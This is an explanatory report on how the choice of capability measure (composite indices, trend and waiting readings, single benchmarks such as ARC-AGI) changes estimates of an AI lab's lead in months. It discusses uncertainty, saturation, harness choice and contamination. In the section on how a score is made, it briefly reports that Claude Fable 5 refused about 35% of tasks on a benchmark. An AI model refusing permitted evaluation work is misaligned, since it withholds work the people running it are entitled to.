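# How the choice of capability measure changes estimates of an AI lab's lead

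## What a frontier lead is and how it is put into months

A frontier lead is the distance between one developer's best AI model and the next developer's best model, on a stated measure of ability. People often express it in time, saying that one company is "three months ahead" of another. Tests produce scores, so someone has to convert the difference between scores into a length of time. There are several ways to do this, and they can give very different answers for the same two companies on the same day.

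AI labs are companies that develop AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, xAI and Meta, and in China DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot. These models are programs that have learned from very large amounts of text and other data to answer questions, write software and carry out tasks. A lab develops a model in private and then releases it, after which outsiders can use and test it. Most tests are benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule, such as a few hundred mathematics problems with known answers. The frontier is the highest capability that any model has reached by a given date, on a stated measure. Each new record is set on a single day, so a graph of the frontier over time looks like a staircase, flat for some weeks or months before each step up.

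The scores come from four kinds of measure. A single benchmark gives the share of its tasks that a model gets right. A composite index combines many benchmarks into one number. In a preference arena, two models answer the same request, a judge picks the better answer, and a statistical method converts the wins and losses into ratings. A time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a human, that a model is expected to complete at a set success rate, such as 50%.

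Most of the examples below use the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), a composite index published by the research organisation Epoch AI. Epoch AI estimates the ability of models and the difficulty of benchmarks together on one scale, set so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet (Anthropic, June 2024) scores 130 and GPT-5 (OpenAI, August 2025) scores 150. Only differences between scores are meaningful. The score tables include release dates, so anyone can repeat the calculations.

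### A lead is not a contribution

A lead is the gap between a lab and its nearest rival. It doesn't measure how far the lab moved the whole field forward, which can be more or less than the lead.

Suppose lab A releases a model in January and lab B reaches the same score in April. A's lead is three months. If B worked independently and would have finished in April anyway, the world got this level of capability three months early because of A. But B may have trained its model on A's outputs, read A's technical report, or learned from A's release that an approach was worth the money. Without A, B might then have needed until the autumn, which would make A's effect on the field much larger than its lead. A's effect can also be smaller than its lead. If a third lab had an equally good model ready for February but shelved it once A had taken the record, A advanced the field by only one month,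 even though the public scores show a three-month lead.

A lead in months does not show whether rivals copied the leading lab or were already close behind. The first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer, are an example. OpenAI released o1-preview and o1-mini on 12 September 2024. In Epoch AI data accessed on 1 September 2026, o1-preview scores 135.77. DeepSeek's R1 followed on 20 January 2025 with 139.72, and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking a day later with 136.19. Both rivals may have copied an idea that OpenAI had shown to work, or they may have been well on the way already. The scores and dates fit both accounts equally well, and choosing between them would require knowing what the rival labs were doing in the summer of 2024. For the same reason, a lead of three months does not imply that the frontier would slip by three months if the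 leading lab stopped work.

### Three readings of "months ahead"

"Ahead by m months" can mean that a lab has been in first place for m months. This first-place reading requires only a record of which lab ranked first and when. It doesn't measure the size of the gap, and the figure keeps growing until another lab takes first place.

On the waiting reading, m is the time until a rival reaches the leader's score. An analyst can also measure backwards from the present, by finding how long ago the frontier was at the level of the rival's best model today. The analyst has to decide what counts as the same score, since two models almost never tie exactly.

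The trend reading divides the gap between two scores by the speed at which the frontier has been rising. For an index that rises g points a year,

m = 12 × (score A − score B) / g.

At 15 points a year, a gap of 5 points is worth four months. Time horizons need a different formula, because they grow by doubling instead of by equal steps. If the horizon at the frontier doubles every D months, it grows by a factor of 2^(t/D) in t months, and solving for t gives

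m = D × log2(horizon A / horizon B).

If the horizon doubles every D months, a horizon twice as long as the rival's means a lead of D months, and one four times as long means a lead of 2D. The evaluation organisation METR measures these horizons, and Epoch AI lists 289 minutes for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and 162 minutes for OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, which came out five days apart in November 2025. The ratio is 1.79, or 0.84 doublings. Epoch AI noted that when it launched the ECI, a gain of 5 points corresponded roughly to one doubling of the horizon. The ECI rises by 15 points a year, so D is about four months and Anthropic's lead is about 3.3 months. If the horizon had doubled every six months instead, the same two results would have meant a lead of about five months.

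The trend reading requires more of the scale than the other two do, because dividing by g assumes that a point is worth the same everywhere. Time in first place and a strict version of the waiting reading depend only on which model scores higher, so stretching or squeezing the scale would not change the months as long as the models stayed in the same order. Epoch AI describes the scale as linear, so in theory a step from 100 to 110 is as impressive as one from 140 to 150. The essay *General capability* objects that modelling assumptions determine these intervals, much as they do for IQ, and that no available measure of capability has a natural unit. The paper behind the index, *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), concedes that a single number cannot cleanly capture what a model can do, and gives simplicity as the main reason for using one.

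This objection is a serious one against statements such as "twice as capable". It matters less for a figure in months, at least when g comes from the same stretch of the scale as the gap. If the index exaggerates differences between 155 and 165, it also exaggerates the yearly rise through that range, and the two errors largely cancel. They may not cancel if g comes from another period.

### A worked example: GPT-5.5 Pro and Claude Fable 5

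OpenAI released GPT-5.5 Pro on 23 April 2026, and Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June. Both labs have since released newer models. In Epoch AI's July 2026 table, GPT-5.5 Pro scores 161.29 and Fable 5 scores 161.00.

On the trend reading with a slope of 15 points a year, OpenAI's lead is 12 × 0.29 / 15 = 0.23 months, or about a week. Measured as the wait between the two releases, it is 47 days, or more than six weeks. This treats the two models as equal, using a 1-point tolerance that Epoch AI uses elsewhere. Without the tolerance, the wait had not ended, because the later model's 161.00 is below GPT-5.5 Pro's 161.29. On the first-place reading, GPT-5.5 Pro was still in the lead on 8 July, after 76 days.

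A week and 47 days are both correct. The waiting reading (47 days) is how long Anthropic took to get there. The trend reading (a week) is the gap that remained when it did, and that gap can change overnight. OpenAI's lead on the trend reading fell from 2.4 months on 8 June, when Anthropic's best model was Claude Opus 4.8 with a score of 158.27, to a week on 9 June.

The slope of 15 points a year is a round figure. Epoch AI fitted two straight segments to the record scores up to December 2025 and found that they rose 15.5 points a year since April 2024 (90% interval 13 to 18) and 8.3 points a year before that. A later Epoch AI analysis divides the models by type instead, and gives 14 points a year for reasoning models and 6 for the non-reasoning models that led in 2023 and 2024. The table applies each of these slopes to the gap between the two models and to the width of the interval around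 Fable 5's score, discussed in the next part.

| Slope (points a year) | Where it comes from | Gap of 0.29 points | Interval of 11.06 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | Non-reasoning models | 18 days | 22 months |
| 8.3 | Frontier before April 2024 | 13 days | 16 months |
| 13 | Low end for the period since April 2024 | 8 days | 10 months |
| 14 | Reasoning models | 8 days | 9.5 months |
| 15 | Round figure | 7 days | 8.8 months |
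| 15.5 | Frontier since April 2024 | 7 days | 8.6 months |
| 18 | High end for the period since April 2024 | 6 days | 7.4 months |

The choice of slope hardly matters for a gap this small, but it can greatly change the estimate for a large one. In August 2023, OpenAI's GPT-4 was 5.1 points ahead of the best model from any other lab, Anthropic's Claude Instant, by the September 2026 scores. That gap equals a lead of ten months at 6 points a year, the pace at the time, but only four and a half months at 14 points a year, because faster progress covers the same gap in less time.

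The date of the table matters more here than the slope. Epoch AI fits all models and benchmarks jointly, so new results can change the score of a model that nobody has retested. In June 2026 ProPakistani (2026) reported Epoch's announcement that Fable 5 had taken first place with 161 points to GPT-5.5 Pro's 160. In July GPT-5.5 Pro led by 0.29 points. In the September data from Epoch AI, Fable 5 leads again, by 162.48 to 161.71. At 14 points a year, a lead of a week for OpenAI has become a lead of about 20 days for Anthropic, although neither model had changed. The lead measured by time in first place also reverses. GPT-5.5 Pro's time in first place now ends on 9 June, after 47 days, and Fable 5 has held first place for 84 days by 1 September. Epoch AI notes that refits rarely change the overall ranking much, but two models less than a point apart can still swap places.

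The refit does not change the waiting reading, which has a tolerance of 1 point. In both tables, the two models count as equal and OpenAI reached that level 47 days earlier.

A variant of the trend reading accounts for release dates by comparing each model with the trend line on the day it came out, rather than with the other model. On Epoch AI's September line, the expected frontier score was 160.13 on 23 April, when GPT-5.5 Pro came out, and 161.95 on 9 June, when Fable 5 did. GPT-5.5 Pro was 1.3 months ahead of the line and Fable 5 about half a month ahead. By this method, OpenAI had the more impressive release, even though Anthropic has the better model in the same data.

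### How sure a lead is

The July table from Epoch AI gives Fable 5 a 90% interval from 158.16 to 169.22. That range is about 11 points wide, or almost nine months of frontier progress at 15 points a year. The interval for GPT-5.5 Pro is slightly wider, from 158.43 to 170.30. The 0.29-point gap between the two models is tiny compared with either interval, so it is not evidence that one model is better than the other.

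It does not follow that every lead of less than nine months is noise. What counts is the uncertainty of the difference, and one cannot read it off two separate intervals, because the two scores may share much of their error. Suppose there are too few hard benchmarks to establish how far a score of 160 really lies above 150. An error in that distance pushes all the models near 160 up or down together and leaves the gaps between them almost as they were. In symbols,

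variance(A − B) = variance(A) + variance(B) − 2 × covariance(A, B).

If the two models' errors were independent, the 90% interval on the difference between their scores would be about 16 points wide, or 13 months. With a correlation of 0.9, it would be about 5 points wide, or four months. Both figures assume that the errors are roughly normal, but the intervals in the table are lopsided. For two models with similar intervals, the difference is more certain than either score if the correlation between their errors exceeds 0.5.

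The shared part seems to have been large in July. GPT-5 scores 150 by definition, yet the July table gives it an interval from 147.33 to 156.34, which suggests that the interval includes movement of the scale itself. Epoch AI's *Methodology* describes rescaling every draw from the statistical fit so that the two anchor models, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5, score exactly 130 and 150. The interval of any other model then describes its position relative to those two. In the September data, GPT-5 accordingly has no interval, and Fable 5's has narrowed to 6.4 points, or five and a half months at 14 points a year. New benchmark results may account for some of the narrowing.

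A better way to test a lead is to refit the index to many random resamples of the benchmark scores and compare the two models within each refit. Epoch AI did this in May 2026 for open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, and closed ones. It counted an open model as having plausibly caught up if it scored higher than an earlier closed model in at least 5% of the resamples. By this lenient rule, open models trailed the frontier by an average of four months between January and late May 2026. When the analysts instead required the open model's central estimate to be strictly higher, the average rose to six months with the same data. The average gap in points was 8, with an interval from 7 to 11, which the trend formula converts to 6.4 months at 15 points a year.

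### How long labs have held first place

GPT-4 has led the ECI for longer than any other model. It led for 352 days, from its release on 14 March 2023 until Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus passed it on 29 February 2024, according to an analysis that Epoch AI announced in *The Epoch Brief* (2026) on 8 July 2026. OpenAI's o1 is second with 98 days, followed by o1-mini with 96, Claude 3.5 Sonnet with 84, GPT-5 with 61 and o3-pro with 58. Seventeen models took the lead after GPT-4, up to June 2026, and the median time in the lead was about seven weeks.

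A lab can stay in first place for longer than any one of its models, because it often replaces its own leading model. On several occasions, a lab has led for about half a year. OpenAI led for 194 days with o1-mini (96 days) and then o1 (98 days). In Epoch AI's September list of record-holders, four OpenAI models in a row (o3, o3-pro, GPT-5 and GPT-5 Pro) cover the 216 days from 16 April to 18 November 2025, when Google DeepMind released Gemini 3 Pro. Another four, starting with GPT-5.2 Pro, cover the 180 days from 11 December 2025 to the release of Fable 5. Individual models now hold first place for less time, partly because labs release models more often.

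The count is also sensitive to very small margins. Epoch AI treats any increase in the central estimate as a change of leader, and says that several reigns would be moderately longer if only statistically significant changes counted. In the September data, Claude 3 Opus, which ended GPT-4's reign, scores only 0.3 points higher, with an interval of nearly 7 points. The index does not score models from before 2023, so an earlier model may also have led for a long time, though Epoch considers this unlikely.

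### Months behind the trend, lab by lab

The next table uses the trend reading to track each lab over time. It is based on data up to February 2026, an earlier version of the ECI that combined 37 benchmarks, and a slope of 15 points a year. The table converts each lab's best score into the date when the trend line passed that score, and gives the fewest and most months the lab has been behind.

| Lab | Fewest months behind | Most months behind |
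|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.6 ahead (December 2024) | 5.7 (September 2024) |
| Google DeepMind | 0.6 ahead (May 2024) | 7.2 (May 2024) |
| xAI | 1.0 (July 2025) | 11.5 (April 2025) |
| Anthropic | 1.2 (February 2025) | 7.1 (February 2025) |
| DeepSeek | 1.8 (January 2025) | 11.9 (December 2024) |
| Alibaba | 3.3 (July 2025) | 10.0 (April 2025) |
| Mistral | 4.6 (July 2024) | 17.8 (February 2026) |
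| Meta | 5.0 (July 2024) | 19.5 (February 2026) |

Google DeepMind's best and worst figures both fall in May 2024, and Anthropic's both fall in February 2025. This can happen because a lab's best score stays the same between releases while the line keeps rising. The lab falls behind by one month every month, and then a new model removes much of that lag in a day. When Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet on 24 February 2025, it went from about seven months behind to about one. An estimate of a lab's lag in "early 2025" could therefore be off by half a year if it doesn't name the day.

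The long lags for Meta and Mistral are from the last month of the data, when both lags were still growing. Meta's shrank when it released Muse Spark on 8 April 2026. In Epoch AI's September data, that model scores 152.56 points, which puts it about six months behind the line on its release date. OpenAI was also nearly six months behind in September 2024, the month it released its first reasoning models. A straight line through the record scores is above the current record just before each big jump, so even the leading lab is then "behind the frontier".

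### The lag of Chinese models

The best-known use of the waiting reading compares countries. Epoch AI found that every model at the ECI frontier from 2023 to the end of 2025 came from the United States, and that Chinese models trailed by an average of seven months, with a range of four to 14. For each day, Epoch took the best Chinese score and calculated how long ago the leading American model had the same score, treating scores within 1 point as equal. The 14-month gap occurred in May 2024, when a Chinese model first matched GPT-4. As of December 2025, no Chinese model had passed OpenAI's o3, which was then eight months old.

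Even with the method settled, the staircase leaves room for disagreement about which date to count the lag from. In Epoch AI's September data, DeepSeek's R1 beat o1-mini 130 days after o1-mini's release, a lag of just over four months, which agrees with the reported minimum. But o1-mini remained the best American model until o1 replaced it on 17 December 2024, 34 days before R1 came out. The lag is about one month if counted from that date, when the frontier rose above R1's level, and a little over two if counted from mid-November, when the trend line passed R1's score.

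Other measures suggest a smaller gap between the two countries. The *AI Index Report 2026*, from the Stanford Institute for Human-Centered AI (HAI), concludes that the gap between the top American and Chinese models has closed almost completely. The best American model led by 2.7% in March 2026, according to figures Business Today (2026) took from the report. On the ECI, the gap that month was about 10 points, or nearly nine months at 14 points a year. The two results differ partly because they use different units. Converting a percentage into months requires dividing it by a rate of improvement, and a small percentage can amount to a long time. For example, 2.7% of the leading ECI score would be more than three and a half months, although percentages have no meaning on the ECI because its zero is arbitrary.

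Moonshot revived the dispute on 16 July 2026 when it announced Kimi K3, an open-weight model. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, the pseudonymous analyst scaling01 (2026) counted the results Moonshot had published on 35 benchmarks and found that Kimi K3 beat OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 and Claude Fable 5 on 12. A lab chooses which results to publish, so a count like this tends to favor its own model.

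In Epoch AI's September data, the best Chinese model before Kimi K3 was Alibaba's Qwen3.7-Max, which was level with Gemini 3 Pro of November 2025 and so almost eight months behind. Kimi K3 scores 157.33, above OpenAI's GPT-5.3 Codex of 5 February 2026 and more than a point below GPT-5.4 Pro of 5 March. The lag therefore fell to 161 days, a little over five months, on the day Kimi K3 was released. The trend line also gives five months. No stronger Chinese model had appeared on the index by 1 September, so the lag had grown to 208 days, almost seven months.

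## Single benchmarks

The ECI scores in the previous section combine percentages from individual benchmarks. Many claims about which lab is ahead are based on comparing these percentages directly, without the index. The percentage of right answers depends partly on how the testers ran the test. A five-point gap can represent two weeks of progress or five months, depending on where on the scale it falls.

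### How a score is made

One good example is the ARC-AGI tests, published by the ARC Prize Foundation, a nonprofit that François Chollet and Mike Knoop founded in 2024. In ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2, each task shows a few pairs of coloured grids that follow a hidden rule, and the model has to apply the rule to a new grid. According to *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), each task in ARC-AGI-2 was solved by at least two people without any training. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) introduced a different kind of test, made up of simple games without instructions. The player has to find out by trial what the controls do and what counts as winning.

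After choosing the tasks, the tester needs a harness, the software that surrounds the model during the test. For the grid puzzles, ARC Prize's harness only gives the model a task, without tools, and collects the grid it produces. A game in ARC-AGI-3 lasts many turns, so the harness also determines what the model can remember from one turn to the next.

The tester then picks an effort setting, which controls how much computation the model may use. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 scored 88.3% on ARC-AGI-2 at its high setting and 90.4% at its maximum, according to ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026). The number of attempts can matter far more. A model with a 50% chance of solving a task on each attempt has an 87.5% chance of solving it at least once in three independent attempts (1 − 0.5³ = 0.875). ARC Prize reports a single run.

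Some benchmark scores combine results from more than one model. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that Claude Fable 5 refused about 35% of the tasks on Agents' Last Exam, and the older Claude Opus 4.8 took over. The evaluators had to separate the answers Fable 5 produced alone from those involving Opus 4.8.

The last step is grading. A grid is either right or wrong, but ARC-AGI-3 compares the number of actions a model needs on each level with a human baseline. The foundation had about 500 members of the public play the games and set each level's baseline at the median number of actions among those who finished it. *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, by Zeng, Wang and colleagues, explains that a score of 100% means completing every level of every game at least as efficiently as that baseline. A score of 60% therefore does not mean that the model won 60%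 of the games.

### Why leads shrink near the top

The usual way to relate a score to the ability behind it is the logistic curve, which the ECI also uses. If c is the model's capability, d the difficulty of the benchmark and a its steepness, the expected score p is

p = 1 / (1 + exp(−a(c − d))).

A model whose capability equals the difficulty scores 50%. The steepness is high when all the tasks are about equally hard, and low when they range from easy to very hard. With a = 1, the curve gives these scores:

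| Capability minus difficulty | Score | Points gained from one more unit |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50.0% | 23.1 |
| 1 | 73.1% | 15.0 |
| 2 | 88.1% | 7.2 |
| 3 | 95.3% | 2.9 |
| 4 | 98.2% | 1.1 |
| 5 | 99.3% | 0.4 |

Suppose two labs' best models are one unit apart. On a moderately hard test they score 73% and 88%, a lead of 15 points. On an easy test they score 98.2% and 99.3%, a lead of about one point, although neither model has changed. The slope of the curve is a × p(1 − p), so a point at 99% represents about 25 times as much capability as a point at 50%. Researchers call a benchmark saturated when the best models score so high that it no longer separates them. The curve is just as flat at the bottom, so a test that is far too hard hides leads as well. Solving for capability undoes the compression:

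c − d = ln(p / (1 − p)) / a.

Small differences near the top can still matter in practice. Going from 98.2% to 99.3% removes more than half of the errors, as does going from 73% to 88%. *General capability* contrasts an autopilot, where the last fraction of a percent may be what counts, with scientific breakthroughs, where any success rate might be transformative. According to the same essay, other curves can fit benchmark results as well as the logistic does, and would put different distances between the models.

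### Sampling error

A small gap may also be luck, because a benchmark is a sample of the questions its designers could have asked. If a model answers a share p of n questions correctly, the standard error of its score is sqrt(p(1 − p)/n). For a score of 80% on 200 questions, about the size of the science test GPQA Diamond, this is sqrt(0.8 × 0.2 / 200) = 0.028, or 2.8 points. The standard error of the gap between two such models is 4 points if their errors are independent, so the gap must be almost 8 points to be statistically significant at the usual 95% confidence level.

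| Score on 200 questions | Standard error of one score | Gap needed | Same gap in capability units (a = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 3.5 points | 9.8 points | 0.4 |
| 80% | 2.8 points | 7.8 points | 0.5 |
| 90% | 2.1 points | 5.9 points | 0.7 |
| 95% | 1.5 points | 4.3 points | 0.9 |

As scores on a test approach 100%, the sampling error shrinks in percentage points but corresponds to a wider range of capability. On a 200-question test, a model that scores 98% gets four questions wrong, and even a rival with a perfect score would not be clearly better. When two equally good models differ on four questions, there is a one-in-eight chance that one of them gets all four right.

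These thresholds are often too strict, because the models are usually tested on the same questions, and only the questions that exactly one model gets right affect the gap. If model A alone solves 14 of the 200 questions and model B alone solves six, A leads by 4 points with a standard error of about 2.2, which is suggestive but not statistically significant at the 95% level.

Mercor publishes error margins for its own tests. Its *Claude Fable 5 tops APEX-SWE with a 20-point lead* (2026) lists scores on the APEX-Agents test of 49.6% ± 3.9 for Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash and 45.0% ± 4.1 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. If the errors are independent, the margin on the gap is sqrt(3.9² + 4.1²) = 5.7 points. The gap is only 4.6 points, so the result does not establish that Google was ahead of Anthropic. Google's 11.2-point lead over OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which scored 38.4%, is well outside the margin.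 On APEX-SWE, Fable 5 came first by 20 points.

### ARC-AGI-2 from 3% to 95.8%

OpenAI's o3 scored 3% on ARC-AGI-2 in May 2025. A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *OpenAI's o3 model scores 3% on the ARC-AGI-2 benchmark*, used the result as evidence that AI with general human-level ability was not close. By December, the best commercial model verified by ARC Prize, Claude Opus 4.5, scored 37.6%. ARC Prize's *Results* lists Claude Fable 5 at 89.2% (June 2026), OpenAI's GPT-6 at 95.0% (2 September) and GPT-6.2 at 95.8% (17 November).

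Most of the apparent slowdown in progress comes from the benchmark's ceiling. Scores rose by 52 points in the six and a half months between Opus 4.5 and Fable 5, and by less than 7 in the next five months, so the monthly pace in raw points fell by about five-sixths. On the logistic scale with a = 1, the gains are 2.6 and 1.0 units, and the monthly pace fell by about half.

Over the 18 months, the frontier rose 6.6 units, or 0.37 a month. At that pace, going from 50% to 55% takes a little over two weeks, while going from 94% to 99% takes five months. Going from 10% to 90% is a rise of 4.4 units and takes 12 months, which is roughly how long ARC-AGI-2 could clearly separate the leading models.

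In November, GPT-6.2 scored 95.8% and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 93.8%. At the average rise of 5.2 points a month, this 2-point gap equals a lead of 12 days. On the logistic scale, the same gap equals 1.1 months at the 18-month pace and 2.1 months at the slower pace since June. Measured by how long Anthropic took to match a score that its rival had already reached, the lead is 68 days, because GPT-6 had already passed 93.8% on 2 September and Fable 5.2 came out on 9 November. All of these estimates depend on a gap that could be due to chance, since even on a 200-task test, scores this high would have to differ by about 4 points to rule chance out.

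ARC-AGI-1 is even closer to its ceiling. Ten models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, released between June and November 2026, all scored exactly 98.5%. The same ten scored between 89.2% and 95.8% on ARC-AGI-2, so at least five months of progress does not show up in ARC-AGI-1 scores.

Other hard tests have also saturated quickly. Opus 4.5 scored below 10% on FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of very difficult mathematics problems, in early 2026. Fable 5 reached 88% in June, according to The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems*. In September, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reported a score of 98%, so any later model can improve on it by at most 2 points.

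### ARC-AGI-3 and the choice of harness

For its first few months, ARC-AGI-3 was too hard to show which lab was ahead. The best verified score was 0.51% at launch in March 2026. In May, ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reported scores of 0.43% for OpenAI's model and 0.18% for Anthropic's. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol reached 7.8% on 9 July, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 set a new record of 30.2% on 24 July.

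These results came from what the foundation now calls the Standard harness, which gives every lab's model the same minimal interface and carries forward only the notes the model writes down. OpenAI objected in *How two settings tripled our ARC-AGI-3 scores* that this setup held its model back. OpenAI trains its models to think in private messages before they act, but the harness discarded those messages after each action and cut off older history. OpenAI reran GPT-5.6 Sol through its own interface, which keeps the reasoning and summarises old history, and reported a higher score than Opus 5's.

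According to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, the foundation replied that it leaves out provider-specific settings to keep comparisons fair. Identical settings can still favor one lab. The Decoder reported that the main dispute was over whether the testers had used an older type of OpenAI interface, which lacked features that Anthropic's already had.

A harness built for the games can raise scores much further. Zeng and colleagues made one in which the model writes the rules of each game as a program, checks the program against what happens and uses it to plan. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 95% on the public games this way, compared with 13% in the official harness. Part of the gain came from extra attempts, since the researchers reran games with scores below 80 at a higher effort setting and kept the better result, but these reruns are very unlikely to explain most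 of the increase.

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 2 September, and the foundation tested it with both the Standard harness and a new Provider Adapter harness, which uses the memory features that a lab has designed for its own model. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives the scores at every effort setting:

| Effort setting | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
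| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

The effort setting changes Astra's score by up to 45 points on the Standard harness and by 3 points with the adapter. This suggests that Astra's main difficulty on the Standard harness was keeping track of what it had already worked out. OpenAI's launch announcement featured Astra's 99.9% score. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, many people compared it with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, which came from the Standard harness. On that harness, Sol scored 7.8% and Astra scored 62.7%.

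In November the choice of harness also determined which lab led. GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% with the adapter and 70.3% on the Standard harness. Claude Fable 5.2 scored 79% on the Standard harness (Mowshowitz 2026, *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*) and 97.7%, evidently with an adapter, in the foundation's results table. OpenAI therefore led by 2.3 points with adapters, and Anthropic led by 8.7 points without them.

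ARC Prize explains that one harness compares models under identical minimal conditions, while the other measures how well each model works with the features its developer built for it. The adapter result is the better guide to what people can do with the models, because they normally use them with those features. But it can no longer measure a lead, because the logistic formula has no finite value for a score of 100% and the grading gives no extra credit for beating the human baseline. GPT-6 Astra already needed 52% fewer actions per level than that baseline.

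The Standard harness can still show a lead, but Anthropic's is short and uncertain. The best score on it rose from 7.8% in July to 79% in November, or 0.94 logistic units a month. At that rate, the 8.7-point gap equals about two weeks of progress. The official scores are also based on only 55 games, according to the foundation's announcement *Anthropic Opus 4.8 is new SOTA on ARC-AGI-3, Score*. With so few games, the standard error of the gap could be as large as 8 points, though it is probably smaller because both models played the same games.

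### Contamination, training for the test and selective reporting

Contamination occurs when test questions get into a model's training data, so that the model can recall answers instead of working them out. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2025) cites studies in which rewording questions, or changing the names in arithmetic problems, shifted scores drastically, although such changes should hardly affect a model that has learned the method.

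The foundation keeps the tasks behind its official scores private, but it has to send them to the labs' servers to test their models. It requires the labs to agree not to store the tasks, and calls the set "semi-private" because some may leak anyway. It also watches for suspicious changes in the gap between scores on public and private tasks. These precautions can delay comparisons. In June 2026 the foundation declined to test Fable 5 because Anthropic's data policy would have exposed the private tasks, according to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*. Its results table now includes Fable 5's scores on ARC-AGI-1 and 2, but not on ARC-AGI-3.

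A lab can also train a model for a test without seeing the actual questions. According to a statement by Chollet, quoted in Willison (2024), OpenAI trained o3 on the public practice tasks for ARC-AGI-1 before it scored 75.7% in December 2024, or 87.5% with 172 times as much computation. This training doesn't break any rules, but it makes o3's score hard to compare with the score of a model that didn't train on the practice tasks.

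Specialised systems can score very highly on a single test. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Yi-Chia Chen won the foundation's 2026 contest on ARC-AGI-2 with 91.25%. The previous year's winning score was 24.03%. Google's Gemini 4 Argon scored 91.3% on a similar set of private tasks. The close scores do not show that Chen's system, which runs offline, can match Gemini at anything else.

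Faulty questions are another source of error. In *Are Benchmarks Reliable?*, Hu, Liang and colleagues (2026) had groups of six models answer each question 20 times, then flagged questions on which better models did worse by more than chance would explain. They flagged 48% to 58% of the questions in GPQA, depending on the group of models, but only 4% to 8% of those in MATH, a mathematics test. Flagged questions are worth checking, though many may be sound. But if even 3% of the answers in a key are wrong, a perfect model scores about 97%, and a lead above that level is not evidence of greater capability.

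Labs also choose which results to publish at launch, as with Kimi K3. Suppose two equally good models take 20 different tests of 200 questions each and score around 80%. Each will probably come out ahead on about ten, and each model's largest lead will average 7.5 points by chance alone. If each lab publishes only the tests its model won, both models will appear to lead on everything. Labs have even more to choose from when a model's real advantage varies between tests. Mowshowitz found that Fable 5.2 gained a lot over Anthropic's own Opus 5.5 on some benchmarks and very little on others, and that Opus 5.5 was still better on a few.

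### The case for single benchmarks

A single benchmark is concrete enough that people can find out why a score was low. The foundation publishes its testing software and replays of the games, and OpenAI could identify the two settings that had lowered its score. Other researchers can repeat the tests on the public tasks. Kearns similarly argues that most benchmarks are public, so others can reproduce the results, and that benchmarks' clear metrics help policymakers understand current performance and researchers identify unsolved problems.

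The results are also easy to interpret without a statistical model. For example, GPT-6 Astra used fewer actions than the median person on 96% of the levels in ARC-AGI-3. Unlike an ECI score, a benchmark score does not change when someone tests another model.

Single benchmarks work best for claims about who reached a given score first. OpenAI reached 95% on ARC-AGI-2 on 2 September 2026, and no other lab in the foundation's table had done so by 20 November, 79 days later. That comparison does not depend on the shape of the logistic curve, although sampling error still applies to scores so close together. It also covers only one kind of puzzle. As Kearns argues, users care whether a system can do mathematics, not how it scores on a particular mathematics test. Many separate tests can give a better estimate of that ability than one test can, even though each has its own faults.

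## Composite indices

Whoever builds a composite index has to decide which tests to include, how much weight to give each one, and how to handle models that lack scores on some of them. Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, runs every model on the same short list of benchmarks and takes a weighted average. Epoch AI's ECI uses whatever scores exist for each model to estimate the capability that would best explain them.

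### The Artificial Analysis weights

Artificial Analysis (2026) released version 4.1 of its Intelligence Index in June 2026 and version 5.0 in October. Both versions use a scale from 0 to 100. The table lists their tests and weights.

| Category | Version 4.1 | Version 5.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Agents (4.1) or knowledge work (5.0) | 34%: GDPval-AA v2 (20), τ³-Banking (14) | 25%: AA-Briefcase (15), AutomationBench-AA (5), GDP.pdf (5) |
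| Coding | 24%: Terminal-Bench 2.1 (16), SciCode (8) | 25%: FrontierCode 2.0 (15), Terminal-Bench 4.0 (10) |
| Science | 24%: Humanity's Last Exam (12), GPQA (6), CritPt (6) | 25%: Terminal-Bench-Science (15), CritPt v2, hard subset (10) |
| General | 18%: AA-Omniscience (12), AA-LCR (6) | 25%: AA-Omniscience v1.1 (15), HLE-Diamond (10) |

Many of these tests are agentic, meaning the model works through a long task with tools instead of answering a single question. AA-Briefcase, for example, consists of tasks from multi-week business projects with thousands of source files. In the Terminal-Bench tests, the model uses a computer's command line. Agentic tests make up 50% of the weight in version 4.1 and 60% in version 5.0.

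Raschka (2026) lists the category scores of Mistral Large 4 on version 5.0 as 40.6 for knowledge work, 18.9 for coding, 13.0 for science and 31.7 for general. Their average is 26.05, close to the official total of 26.0.

AA-Briefcase produces an Elo rating instead of a percentage. Artificial Analysis converts the rating to a share between 0 and 1 with the formula (Elo − 500) / 2000, and 100 Elo points are then worth 0.75 points on the index. It freezes each model's rating when the model joins the index, so adding new models doesn't change old totals.

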